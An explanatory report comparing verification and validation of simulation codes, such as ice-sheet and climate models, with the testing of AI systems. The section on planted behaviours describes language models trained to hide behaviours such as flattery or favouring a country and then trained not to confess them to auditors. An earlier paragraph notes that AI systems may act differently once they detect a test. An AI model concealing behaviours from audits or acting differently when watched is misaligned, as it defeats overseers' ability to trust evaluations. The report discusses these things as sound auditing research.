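# Ensemble validation of simulation codes as a model for testing AI systems, and where the comparison fails

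## How simulation codes and AI systems are tested

A simulation code is a program that computes approximate solutions to the equations describing a physical system. Meteorologists use such codes to forecast storms, engineers to design aircraft, and glaciologists to estimate how much melting ice will raise the sea. People often use a code because nobody can run the real experiment, so they need other grounds for trusting the output. They check the program against known answers, run it many times under different settings, and compare its results with whatever measurements exist.

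Developers test AI systems in a way that looks similar. They run a system on a set of tasks and infer from the results how it will behave once deployed to users. How much they can borrow from the validation of simulation codes depends largely on whether a sample of runs can certify behaviour across every setting at which a system could run, and on which assumptions behind that certification learned systems violate.

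### An ice-sheet code and its parts

*Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification for Ice Sheet Simulations* (Aretz, Gunzburger and colleagues, 2024) models the Greenland ice sheet from 2015 to 2050. The set-up has the same parts as nearly every simulation.

It starts from governing equations. At the scale of an ice sheet, ice behaves as a very viscous fluid that thins as it shears, as *Performance portable ice-sheet modeling with MALI* (2022), a description of another ice-sheet code, puts it. Aretz and colleagues solve three linked partial differential equations. One conserves energy and gives the temperature of the ice, one conserves momentum and gives its velocity, and one conserves mass and gives its thickness. The equations depend on each other, because the viscosity $\mu$ in the momentum equation follows

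$$\mu = \frac{B(T)}{\sqrt{2}}\,\|\dot\varepsilon\|^{-(n-1)/n}$$

where $B(T)$ is the rigidity of ice at temperature $T$, $\dot\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the ice deforms, and $n$ is usually 3. With that value, ice deforming eight times as fast has a quarter of the viscosity.

These equations, which Aretz and colleagues solve, are a "higher-order" simplification of the full Stokes equations, which glaciologists trust most. The full equations have four unknown fields (three velocity components and the pressure), and the simplification has two. Aretz and colleagues report that in an international comparison of 21 Greenland models, none solved the full equations, seven solved the higher-order ones, and the other 14 solved even simpler ones.

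The code solves the equations on a grid because a computer cannot solve them at every point. The cells here are 100 metres to 15 kilometres across, in five layers. The code also needs parameters, which are values that the equations use but do not determine. The difficult ones for Greenland are the friction between ice and rock at each point of the bed and the heat rising from the ground below, since nobody can observe the friction directly. Finally, the code needs starting conditions, which are the temperature, velocity and thickness of the ice everywhere on the first day. To get these, Aretz and colleagues assumed that the ice was in balance in 1989 and ran the code forward to 2015.

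A run is one execution of a code, or one trial of an AI system, at fixed settings. The parameter space is the set of all possible settings, and a regime is a region of that space where the system shows one kind of behaviour. For example, ice frozen to its bed creeps, while ice on a thawed bed slides. Near the border between the two regimes, a small change in friction or heat can greatly change how the ice moves.

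Each run produces a history of the whole ice sheet, but the aim of the study is to estimate one number, the mass lost by 2050. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) calls such a number a quantity of interest and argues that a statement about error has a firm basis only when it refers to a specified quantity of interest. For example, a code can get the average stress in a machine part right but the maximum stress wrong.

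### Verification, calibration, validation, prediction

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) outlines the full sequence of work for Humboldt Glacier in Greenland.

The first step is verification, which checks that a code solves its equations correctly and uses no data from nature. Code verification tests for bugs using problems with known answers, including "manufactured" answers that the tester chooses in advance. Solution verification estimates how much error the grid causes in a particular run. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, describes verification as mathematics, or solving the chosen equations correctly, and validation as physics, or choosing the correct equations.

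Calibration means choosing a model's uncertain parameters so that its output fits measurements. Aretz and colleagues picked their reference friction field $\alpha$ by minimising a misfit between the simulated surface velocity $\mathbf{v}(\alpha)$ and the observed one. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$J(\alpha) = 180\int_{\Gamma_s}\|\mathbf{v}(\alpha)-\mathbf{v}_{\rm obs}\|^2\,dS + 0.6\int_{\Gamma_s}\left(\log\frac{\|\mathbf{v}(\alpha)\|}{\|\mathbf{v}_{\rm obs}\|}\right)^2 dS + 8\times10^{-6}\int_{\Gamma_b}\|\nabla\alpha\|^2\,dS$$

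with the first two integrals over the surface $\Gamma_s$ and the last over the bed $\Gamma_b$. Fast-moving ice dominates the first term. The logarithm in the second gives slow ice a say, and the third penalises friction fields that jump about. A code that reproduces the surface velocities after this has not passed a test, because someone adjusted it until it did.

Validation tests a model against measurements to check that it is accurate enough for a stated use. For Humboldt, Jakeman and colleagues would calibrate on surface velocities and validate on how fast the grounding line, where the ice lifts off the rock and begins to float, has moved over the last decade. The code used by Aretz and colleagues can't be tested this way because it treats all the ice as resting on rock, a simplification that affects 0.22% of the area, and so has no grounding line. That simplification is probably harmless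 for projecting total mass loss to 2050, but it would disqualify the code for a study of floating ice.

*An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (Schwer, 2006) gives two rules for this step. Verification must come before validation, because a serious bug can lead to a false conclusion about the physics. Experimenters should also withhold their results until the modellers have finished their runs, because modellers who can see the results tend to tune their models to match, and then describe a calibrated model as validated.

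Prediction, the last step, uses the code where nobody has compared it with data, for example to estimate Humboldt's mass in 2100. The National Research Council's committee illustrated the difficulty with a bowling ball and a 60-metre tower. Suppose gravitational acceleration is unknown but lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. Drops from 10 to 50 metres are used to estimate it, and a drop from 60 metres agrees well with the model. The model can then predict how long a fall from 100 metres would take, but the error bar covers only uncertainty about gravity and the stopwatch. The model leaves out air resistance, which hardly affects a bowling ball at these speeds but would affect a basketball. Even for the bowling ball, the committee wrote, confidence in the 100-metre prediction is hard to quantify formally.

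### Where the standards came from

*Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Lee, Ghia and colleagues, 2016), a presentation from a committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), credits AIAA with the first engineering standards document on verifying and validating simulations. That document, the *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), built on terms from the Society for Computer Simulation and the US Department of Defense. Its drafters called existing methods "ad hoc", chose the lowest of AIAA's three levels (guide, recommended practice, standard), and did not intend it for certifying codes. They also restricted the word "prediction" to conditions outside past validation. On their account, verification and validation show how accurate a model was on past problems, but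 do not directly establish how accurate it will be on the next one.

A solid mechanics group formed in 1999, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) chartered it in 2001. Its members expected to adapt the AIAA text with little trouble, but the work took five years. ASME's *Guide for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2006) contains no step-by-step procedure because the field was not ready for one. Schwer, who chaired the committee, compared much of the subject to the philosophy of science. A companion guide for fluid flow and heat transfer came out in 2009. In 2012, the National Research Council's committee took its definition of validation from AIAA, treated uncertainty quantification as equally important, and insisted that neither verification nor validation has a yes-or-no answer, since both measure differences.

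The documents have since become slightly more formal in status. The solid-mechanics guide became ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), reaffirmed in 2025, although its stated purpose is still to provide a common language and general guidance. AIAA moved up one level to a recommended practice with *Code Verification in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2021), which covers the most mathematical part of the subject, where one would expect agreement soonest. ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* (2026) also lists a May session for a subcommittee on AI and machine-learning models.

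### Three kinds of ensemble

A single simulation run does not show how much the result would change under another defensible set-up. To estimate this, scientists use an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in starting conditions, parameters or the model used. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, distinguishes ensembles by which of these varies.

An ensemble that varies only the starting conditions shows how far apart runs with nearly identical starts drift. Weather forecasters need this because they never know the current state of the atmosphere exactly. According to *WeatherBench 2* (2023), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs one control forecast and 50 perturbed ones out to 15 days, with perturbations that reflect errors in the observations, among other things. It also varies the physics at random during each run, so the differences between runs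 don't come only from the starting conditions. Climate scientists use the same design to measure natural variability. They need a dedicated ensemble because, as Ouranos' *Ensembles of climate simulations* explains, natural variability is present in every climate run, but nobody can separate its share if parameters or models vary as well.

Varying one model's parameters instead shows how much uncertainty about their values affects its results. Aretz and colleagues study this effect for Greenland's friction and ground heat, on which the published datasets disagree.

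A multi-model ensemble runs codes from different groups on the same problem to see how much the answer depends on modeling choices. Its spread is hard to interpret. For ice sheets, *Neural posterior inference with state-space models for calibrating ice sheet simulators* (2025) attributes the broad spread to a mix of differences in numerics, physics, starting conditions, parameter values and grid resolution. The members are also not random samples, and *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) suggests thinking of each as one group's best guess. There is no compelling basis for averaging them with equal weights, and according to *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), climate scientists still have no robust general method for choosing other weights.

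### An AI evaluation suite

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks, with prompts, tools and graders, used to measure an AI system. In a suite that measures how well a system repairs software, each task is a program with a known bug and a set of hidden checks that the program will pass only after a proper repair. The prompt is the text the system receives, which includes a description of the fault, instructions and perhaps an example.

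The system itself is usually a language model, a neural network whose numerical weights training has fixed. At each step it assigns a number $z_i$ to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The sampling settings control this draw. The temperature $\tau$ sets how often the model picks lower-scoring tokens. When it is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the top-scoring one. The random seed determines the random numbers used in the draws. Because the model computes each token from the text so far, a single different draw early on can change the rest of the attempt.

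Tools let the system do more than produce text. It may open files, run commands or search the web, and the results go back into its input. The files, accounts and simulated users that it can reach make up its environment. When the attempt ends, a grader turns it into a mark. Here the grader is a short program that runs the hidden checks; for an essay it might be a person or a second language model with a marking scheme. With $m$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, and $x_{ij}=1$ when run $j$ of task $i$ passes, the score is

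$$S=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}x_{ij}$$

A system can score 0.7 by always solving seven tasks in ten and never solving the other three, or by solving each task 70% of the time. Test suites for dangerous behaviour have the same parts, except that the grader might count how often the system assists with a forbidden request.

The National Research Council's glossary defines a parameter as a term that stays fixed during a computation, and includes starting conditions, physical constants and boundary values. This report uses the word in that broad sense, so an AI test has many parameters. Machine-learning engineers use the same word for a network's weights.

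| What can vary in an AI test | Nearest counterpart in simulation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Starting conditions | Measurement error tells a forecaster how far to perturb a temperature; nothing comparable does so for a sentence |
| Random seed for sampling | Seed of the random nudges in a weather code's physics | The closest match here |
| Tools | Optional physics modules | A new tool changes what the system can do as well as how accurately it does it |
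| Environment | Boundary conditions, such as air temperature over the ice | The system can alter its environment during the run |
| Training seed | A second calibration that fits the data equally well | The weights have no physical meaning, and a second training run of a large model is very expensive |
| Model version | A new release of the code, or another member of a multi-model ensemble | Outsiders often cannot find out what changed |

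*Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (2024) ran Pangu-Weather, a neural network that forecasts weather, from many slightly different starting conditions. The paper notes that such ensembles account for uncertainty about the starting conditions but not about the model. An evaluation that repeats each task under new seeds, with one wording and one model version, has the same limitation. Its error bar can be narrow and still exclude the score that a reworded prompt would have produced.

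### Three ways to draw the comparison

The AI system can be compared to the simulation code, and the correct answers to nature. A benchmark score is then a validation result, like the misfit between simulated and measured ice velocities. However, the AI system has no counterpart to the written equations that a code approximates. An engineer can ask whether the program solves those equations and, separately, whether they describe ice. Nobody has written down the equations for repairing software, so verification in the strict sense is impossible, and a wrong answer cannot be traced to either a bug or a bad theory. People also produce the correct answers. Measurements of a glacier's speed are noisy, but the speed itself does not depend on who measures it, whereas the right answer to a question such as whether some advice was good may depend on who judges it.

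Alternatively, the evaluation suite stands for the code and deployment stands for nature. The suite is then a simplified imitation of the world in which the system will work, and the same score becomes a prediction that someone still has to validate against what happens in use. The real AI system is present in both the suite and deployment, like a real wing tested in a wind tunnel and then flown, so the gap between the two comes from everything around the system, including the tasks and the users.

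Good measurements of that gap are scarce. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines automated driving, where the public record is unusually rich. California collected reports of test drives in which the automated system disengaged, but companies drove different routes under different conditions, and the state did not intend the reports for ranking companies. Crash counts mean little without the miles driven. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles, while one study of the operator Waymo had data from 7.14 million.

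This version of the comparison has a further weakness, because an AI system may pick up signs that it is in a test and may act on them. Physical science avoids this problem, since an object such as a wing cannot detect that it is in a wind tunnel. King (2026) remarks in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not try to deceive the experimenter.

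The remaining case needs no analogy, because a learned model replaces a physical code, as Pangu-Weather does in weather forecasting. In the Humboldt example, which Jakeman and colleagues base loosely on a published study, a neural network learns from a conventional code's runs to compute the glacier's velocity from its thickness and friction. The same satellites measure the same ice, so calibration and validation carry over almost unchanged. Training sets the network's weights so that it imitates the code. Calibration then keeps those weights fixed and searches for the friction that makes the network match observed velocities. Verification, which comes earlier, is harder to carry over. When an engineer refines the grid of a conventional code, theory gives the rate at which the error should shrink, and a slower rate can reveal a bug. For most neural networks no such rate is known, and adding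 data or enlarging the network often stops helping well before the error vanishes.

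## Checking a program against answers known in advance

Code verification needs problems with known exact answers, but very few exist for realistic equations, and most of those don't test every term. Roy points out that when fluid lies between two parallel plates and one of them slides, the velocity changes linearly across the gap, so the diffusion term, a second derivative, is zero everywhere. A program with the wrong coefficient on that term would still compute this flow correctly. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, recalls early, misleading claims about commercial fluid codes based on such comparisons.

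### Choosing the answer first

The method of manufactured solutions gets round the shortage by working backwards. A tester picks an answer and then finds a problem that has it. Roache demonstrates this on the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional stand-in for the equations of fluid flow:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+u\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}-\alpha\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}=0$$

The chosen answer is $U(t,x)=A+\sin(x-Ct)$, which does not solve this equation. Substituting it into the left-hand side leaves

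$$Q=-C\cos B+(A+\sin B)\cos B+\alpha\sin B,\qquad B=x-Ct$$

Replacing the zero on the right with $Q$ makes $U$ an exact solution. The tester enters $Q$ into the program as a source term, which would normally describe something like a heater inside the material, and takes the starting and boundary values from $U$. This requires only differentiation, which computer-algebra software can do even for very long equations.

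$U$ need not resemble anything in nature. Roache's other example is $e^x\sin t$. $U$ should be smooth, and it should make every term of the equations contribute roughly equally. A sum of separate functions of $t$, $x$ and $y$ would be a bad choice for equations that contain $\partial^2u/\partial x\,\partial y$, because that derivative would always be zero.

The tester then runs the program on finer and finer grids. Once the spacing $h$ is small enough, the error of a correct program is close to $gh^p$, where $g$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of accuracy. Two runs whose spacings differ by a factor $r$ give the observed order:

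$$p=\frac{\ln(E_{\rm coarse}/E_{\rm fine})}{\ln r}$$

Theory gives the order of accuracy that a program should have. Roy ranks comparing the observed order with the theoretical one as the strictest of four criteria for a code. The other three, from weakest to strongest, are an expert's opinion that the output looks right, a check that the error on one grid is small, and a check that the error shrinks as the grid is refined.

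### A worked example

Take the equation $-u''=f$ between $x=0$ and $x=1$, with $u=0$ at both ends, and choose $u=\sin\pi x$. Differentiating twice gives $f=\pi^2\sin\pi x$. A program that uses central differences replaces the second derivative with values at three neighbouring grid points and solves

$$\frac{-u_{i-1}+2u_i-u_{i+1}}{h^2}=f_i$$

A Taylor expansion shows that the replacement is off by about $h^2u''''/12$, so the order should be 2. The table gives the largest error on each of three grids for a correct program and three faulty ones.

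| Program | $h=0.1$ | $h=0.05$ | $h=0.025$ | Observed order, last two grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.00827 | 0.00206 | 0.000514 | 2.00 |
| Reads $f$ one grid point too far to the right | 0.0917 | 0.0397 | 0.0182 | 1.13 |
| Makes the second derivative 1% too large | 0.00172 | 0.00786 | 0.00939 | −0.26 |
| Uses the average of $f$ at the two neighbouring points | 0.0411 | 0.0103 | 0.00257 | 2.00 |

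The correct program's error falls to a quarter each time. Reading $f$ from the wrong point is a first-order mistake, so with that bug the fraction of the error that remains each time approaches one half.

With the 1% mistake, the faulty program is almost five times as accurate as the correct one on the coarsest grid, because the mistake and the grid error partly cancel. A comparison on that grid alone would therefore favour the faulty program. Refining the grid reveals the mistake, because the faulty program's error rises towards 0.0099 instead of approaching zero.

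The program in the last row passes, although its errors are five times too large. The error from its mistake shrinks as $h^2$, like the error of the method itself, so the order stays at 2. The order test cannot reveal mistakes of this kind, and *Rigorous Code Verification* (Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan, 2019) offers a tool to use alongside it.

### Planted mistakes and real ones

*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) describes a blind test of the method. Knupp planted mistakes in a full fluid-dynamics code that Salari had developed and verified, and Salari then tested the altered versions. One of the 21 cases was a placebo with no mistake. According to Roache, Salari detected all ten coding mistakes that would have affected accuracy, along with several less serious ones. As expected, the tests did not detect several formal mistakes that left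 the order of accuracy unchanged.

Finding all ten mistakes would be weak evidence on its own, since a method that misses a quarter of such mistakes would still find ten in a row about 6% of the time. The result is persuasive because, in theory, any mistake that changes the order must show up in the measured order, provided the chosen solution exercises the faulty line.

Comparing answers also cannot reveal a mistake that only slows down the solver, because the answers stay the same. The method doesn't test robustness either. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, does not count even a crash as a failure of verification, because a crash does not mislead anyone.

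Manufactured solutions also reveal mistakes that nobody planted. In *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Pautz (2001) applied them to Attila, a Los Alamos radiation transport code. The tests exposed mistakes in the input routines and in the handling of boundary data, and a division by zero when two scattering parameters were equal. The Attila team had thought that every quantity converged at third order, but the tests showed that only averages did and the rest converged at second order. The method can be almost too sensitive. Roache describes a commercial groundwater code in which a first-order error in a single corner cell reduced the whole solution to first order.

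The test itself can contain mistakes. Pautz at first entered the source values without the weighting that Attila's numerical method requires, and this alone changed the observed order. Roache recounts another case in which the algebra software wrote its constants with too few digits, which spoiled the first round of results. A failed test therefore means that the code, the test or the theory contains a mistake, and someone still has to find out which.

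The method also has practical drawbacks. Testers must be able to add source terms to the code, and each option that changes the equations needs new ones. Shock waves, across which the solution jumps, were an open problem when Roy reviewed the field in 2004, but several groups have since found ways to treat them. Low adoption is probably the bigger problem. Roache, citing a 2015 reassessment by Roy, warns users not to assume that a commercial, open-source or government code has been verified, even though the main techniques are decades old.

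### From a few tests to every regime

A few tests can support a conclusion about untested regimes because simulation codes reuse the same instructions across regimes. A Burgers code, for example, has three terms, and the same few lines compute them whether the flow is fast or slow. Pautz writes that the code "makes no distinction" between real problems and artificial ones. A wrong coefficient is therefore wrong in every problem where its term matters, and one such problem is enough to expose it.

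Lax's equivalence theorem applies to well-posed linear problems that start from given conditions and run forward in time. For these problems, a consistent numerical scheme converges to the exact solution if and only if it is stable. A scheme is consistent if its grid equations approach the original equations as the grid spacing shrinks, and it is stable if errors do not grow as the run proceeds.

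Verifying a code's order of accuracy shows that the error will go to zero at a known rate as the grid is refined, even on problems that nobody has tried. It doesn't guarantee that the error is small on a grid that is practical to run. Roache stresses that a verified order of 2 doesn't provide an error estimate for a new problem, so users have to refine the grid again for each one. For some equations, they can instead compute an error bound from the residual, the amount by which an approximate solution fails to satisfy the equations.

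The argument has gaps even for simulation codes. Lax's theorem holds only for linear equations, and the equations for ice and air are not linear. Roache saw no chance of a sweeping theorem that would prove fluid codes correct by this method, and claimed only that it verified a certain class of codes "beyond a reasonable doubt". A code may also switch formulas near a shock, or apply a limit outside some range of a parameter, and a test that never runs that branch of the code does not check it.

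Input options multiply the branches a program can take. Copps and Carnes (2014), in *Code Verification*, describe Sierra, a family of engineering codes at Sandia National Laboratories with 12,827 input options and 16,485 automated tests. That many options form about 82 million pairs. Software engineers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests execute. The Sierra team's tool measures coverage of the features a particular user needs. It reads the input file for a planned run and reports what percentage of the features in it appear in at least one verification test, and what percentage of the pairs appear together in one. The user learns little about the other 12,000 options, which that run does not need.

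Testing many of a code's features is of little use if the tests are lax. In *A Code Verification Checklist*, Knupp and Ober (2008) propose a table that lists features against the tests passed and grades each feature from 0 to 3. A feature gets a 3 only if the tests cover all its aspects and compare results with an exact solution as the grid is refined. The code's overall grade is the lowest grade of any feature. Knupp and Ober admit that the scale is subjective and that Sandia had reached no consensus on how to do any of this.

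Testers can also greatly reduce the number of combinations by arguing that some parts do not interact. Roache gives the example of radioactive decay, which a tester can verify separately from the flow of the fluid that carries the radioactive material. The argument depends on knowing how the code is put together.

### The same argument applied to a neural network

A neural network is also a finite program, and quite a short one. It turns input into output by repeating a few kinds of arithmetic operation many times, and programmers can check each operation against answers worked out in advance. These checks verify the software that runs the network, but they do not test the weights, which largely determine whether the network's answers are right.

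Code coverage hardly helps to test a network's weights. In an ordinary network, nearly every input runs every line of the program, so coverage is complete after one run. Researchers have proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input drives above some threshold. But this is a much weaker check than exercising every term of an equation, because a neuron's effect on the output depends on which other neurons are active, while the diffusion term has the same formula whatever the other terms are doing.

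In one common design, each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, and each pattern of active neurons gives a different formula for the output. A single layer of 50 such neurons can have up to $2^{50}$ patterns, about $10^{15}$. Yet if the neurons have no constant offsets, almost any input and its negative will together activate every neuron at least once, so two runs can give full neuron coverage. The Sierra team has a similar problem with pairs of options, but their options have names and documented purposes, and an engineer can often say which ones interact.

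Learned models also lack a convergence theory. Jakeman and colleagues name three obstacles to verifying them: their convergence rates are unknown, their error can level off early, as discussed for the Humboldt network, and there is no general procedure for refining them. A grid can be refined by halving its spacing, but someone who doubles a network's training data must also decide whether to make the network wider, deeper or neither. Jakeman and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the optimiser, which can settle in a local minimum or near a saddle point instead of finding the best weights.

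That removes the most useful signal in the worked example, where an error that levelled off near 0.0099 revealed the bug. A network's error can level off even when its software has no bug.

These obstacles do not affect every learned model. Gaussian processes and polynomial chaos expansions, two kinds of statistical model fitted to simulation output, have enough theory for a convergence test. So do some methods that learn to map one function to another. For other models, Jakeman and colleagues recommend running convergence tests anyway and repeating the training with different data samples and random seeds.

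They also suggest a test that comes close to a manufactured solution. A tester gives a model random parameters, generates data from it, trains a fresh model on those data, and compares the result with the original. A perfect answer exists because the data came from a model of the same kind, so a large error must come from the data sample, the optimiser or a bug. For neural networks it makes more sense to compare predictions than weights, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. The test is a good check on a training program, but it provides no evidence about a network trained on other data, such as human text, for which no original model exists.

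Jakeman and colleagues also argue that the usual practice of scoring a trained model on data kept out of training is not enough to estimate its numerical error, because one score does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model. This kind of test is the second-weakest criterion on Roy's scale, and it is the criterion by which the program with the 1% mistake scored better than the correct program.

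### Problems with computed answers

For AI systems, the closest equivalent of a manufactured solution is a problem built backwards from its answer. To test algebra, a program can pick the roots 3 and −7, multiply out $(x-3)(x+7)$, and ask the system to solve $x^2+4x-21=0$. To test software repair, it can break one line of a working program. The tester knows the answer without solving the problem, and can produce as many new problems as needed and make them harder at will. Wrong answer keys, which are common in hand-written tests, become rare, although a generator can have bugs just as manufactured source terms can.

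Testing a language model on problems with known answers doesn't show how it will do on other problems. A manufactured solution can be as unnatural as the tester likes, because a simulation code applies the same formulas to it as to a real glacier. But nobody has shown that a language model handles machine-made equations the same way it handles a customer's badly worded question, and its output can depend on wording that doesn't affect the mathematics.

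The difficulty setting can't replace the grid spacing either. In the order test, theory predicts how the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, so results from three grids support a claim about a fourth. No theorem lets a tester who has seen a system multiply four-digit and then six-digit numbers correctly conclude that it will do the same with eight digits. A high score on generated problems is still good evidence about further problems from the same generator, but that evidence comes from sampling rather than theory.

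### Models with planted behaviours

Testers can also choose in advance how a model will misbehave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this to test methods of alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI system. They took several techniques from a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, but that study and other earlier work had produced only a handful of models suitable for such tests.

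Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. Some versions learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further, in one of two ways, not to disclose it. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of training them in and the two ways of suppressing disclosure gave 56 models. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

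The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It questioned each model at length and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. Each combination of model and tools had 16 audits. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had an auxiliary model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

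Although this experiment has trained models on both sides, it corresponds to Salari and Knupp's blind test rather than to the use of manufactured solutions to check a code. Knupp's planted mistakes measured how well the method detects mistakes, not whether some other fluid code was correct. Similarly, the 58.0% describes how an auditing tool performed on a set of 56 models. To the extent that this is verification, it verifies the tool. The model that a developer plans to release remains untested until someone applies the tool to it.

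The instrument is also harder to trust than Salari and Knupp's, because no theory explains which behaviours an audit will find. Sheshadri and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. When the model had learned it from documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits. When the model had learned it from conversations and then received the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession, that tool's advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared. Behaviours that arise by accident in normal training aren't planted in either way, so neither result obviously applies to them.

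The scoring is also generous. All 56 models have something to find, so none serves as a control, and the auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The score therefore does not measure how often the auditor raises false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 of the models, and the published scores seem to include these, which may make the tools look slightly better than they are.

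The detection rate matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten hides a bad behaviour and an auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor detects 58% of hidden behaviours, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If the auditor detects 35%, the chance falls only to about 6.7%. A developer would have to know how detectable accidental behaviours are compared with planted ones to choose between the two figures, and tests with planted behaviours cannot provide that comparison.

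## Testing whether a changed system still behaves the same

Developers change a simulation code far more often than they verify it from scratch. They move it to a new computer, update the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) or rewrite a slow routine, and then need to know whether it still behaves as before. The simplest check is for bit-for-bit reproducibility, in which developers run both versions from the same starting conditions and check whether every digit of the output matches.

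Climate modellers long checked that a changed code reproduced its earlier output exactly, but many harmless changes fail this check. *Ensemble Consistency Tests for ESM Development* (Baker, 2024) lists what must stay fixed for the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a global climate code, to reproduce its output exactly, including the software version, the compiler and its settings, the parameters, the starting conditions and the hardware. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The simulated atmosphere is chaotic, so that small difference soon grows into different weather. Two equally good versions of the code can therefore produce different weather on a given day but the same climate.

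When CESM moved to a new machine, its developers used to simulate several hundred years of climate there, typically 400, and compare the result with the same simulation on a trusted machine. A senior climate scientist then decided whether the two climates were the same. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) replaced this slow and subjective procedure with a statistical test of whether the new runs can be distinguished from an ensemble of accepted ones.

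### An ensemble as the reference

The reference ensemble has 151 runs on a trusted machine, each simulating one year. The runs differ only in random perturbations to the initial air temperature, of order $10^{-14}$. Perturbations this small should not change the climate, so the spread among the runs shows how much the output varies when nothing important has changed.

The test averages each output variable over the year and the globe. Baker and colleagues dropped 14 variables that were redundant or never varied, which left 120. Many of these rise and fall together, so counting how many lie outside their normal range would count the same deviation several times. Principal component analysis avoids this by combining the variables into new quantities that are uncorrelated across the ensemble. The $k$-th component of a run is

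$$s_k=\sum_{v=1}^{120}P_{vk}\,\frac{x_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $x_v$ is the run's global mean for variable $v$, and $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of that variable across the ensemble. The analysis chooses the weights $P_{vk}$ so that the first component captures as much of the variation as possible (here 21%), the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Components can also expose odd combinations of ordinary values. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the example of heavy rain without clouds.

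To test a changed version, a user makes three one-year runs and computes the first 50 components for each run. The version fails if at least three components each lie more than two standard deviations from the ensemble mean in at least two of the three runs.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues show how to estimate the false-alarm rate of this rule. A normally distributed component lies outside two standard deviations with probability $r=0.0455$. It does so in at least two of three runs with probability

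$$p=3r^2(1-r)+r^3\approx0.006$$

and the chance that three or more of $N$ independent components do so is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{N}{j}p^j(1-p)^{N-j}$$

For $N=50$ this comes to about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues set their thresholds by simulation, aiming for 0.5%. The formula is optimistic because real components are not exactly normal and a finite ensemble gives only an estimate of their spread.

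### What the test caught

| Change | Expected result | Components outside the range in at least two runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five changes of compiler, optimisation or threading | Pass | 0 to 2 | All passed |
| Dust emission factor cut from 0.55 to 0.45 | Fail | 9 | Failed |
| Nine other physical or numerical parameters | Fail | 24 to 45 | All failed |
| Horizontal diffusion coefficient cut by 10% | Fail | 1 | Passed |
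| Nine set-ups on other machines | Pass | 0 to 5 | Six passed, three failed |
| Intel 15 compiler with aggressive optimisation | Unknown | 38 | Failed |

The test detected 10 of the 11 parameter changes that climate scientists expected to matter. It uses annual global means, so it had little chance of detecting the other, which affects small-scale features and the extremes of variables such as precipitation but leaves their averages almost unchanged.

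The three machines that failed had only four or five components outside the range, close to the threshold of three. Baker and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of them, Mira and Blue Waters, and compared the results with four different reference ensembles. Some sets of runs passed and others failed, so these cases were borderline. The compiler result was clear. The same compiler passed at a milder optimisation setting, which suggests a fault in the aggressive setting, but finding it in about 1.5 million lines of code would have taken a long time, so the team avoided that compiler.

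The method has also caught mistakes that nobody planted. An early version of the method revealed a bug in the code that simulates clouds. The bug appeared only on Mira, which stores the bytes of a number in the opposite order from the other machines. Later, developers installed a new sea-ice model that was supposed to leave the simulated climate unchanged. With each of three compilers, 19 or 20 principal components fell outside the range, and an investigation found several errors. Earlier tests of the sea-ice model on its own had missed these errors because they did not cover the mode in which CESM prescribes where the ice is.

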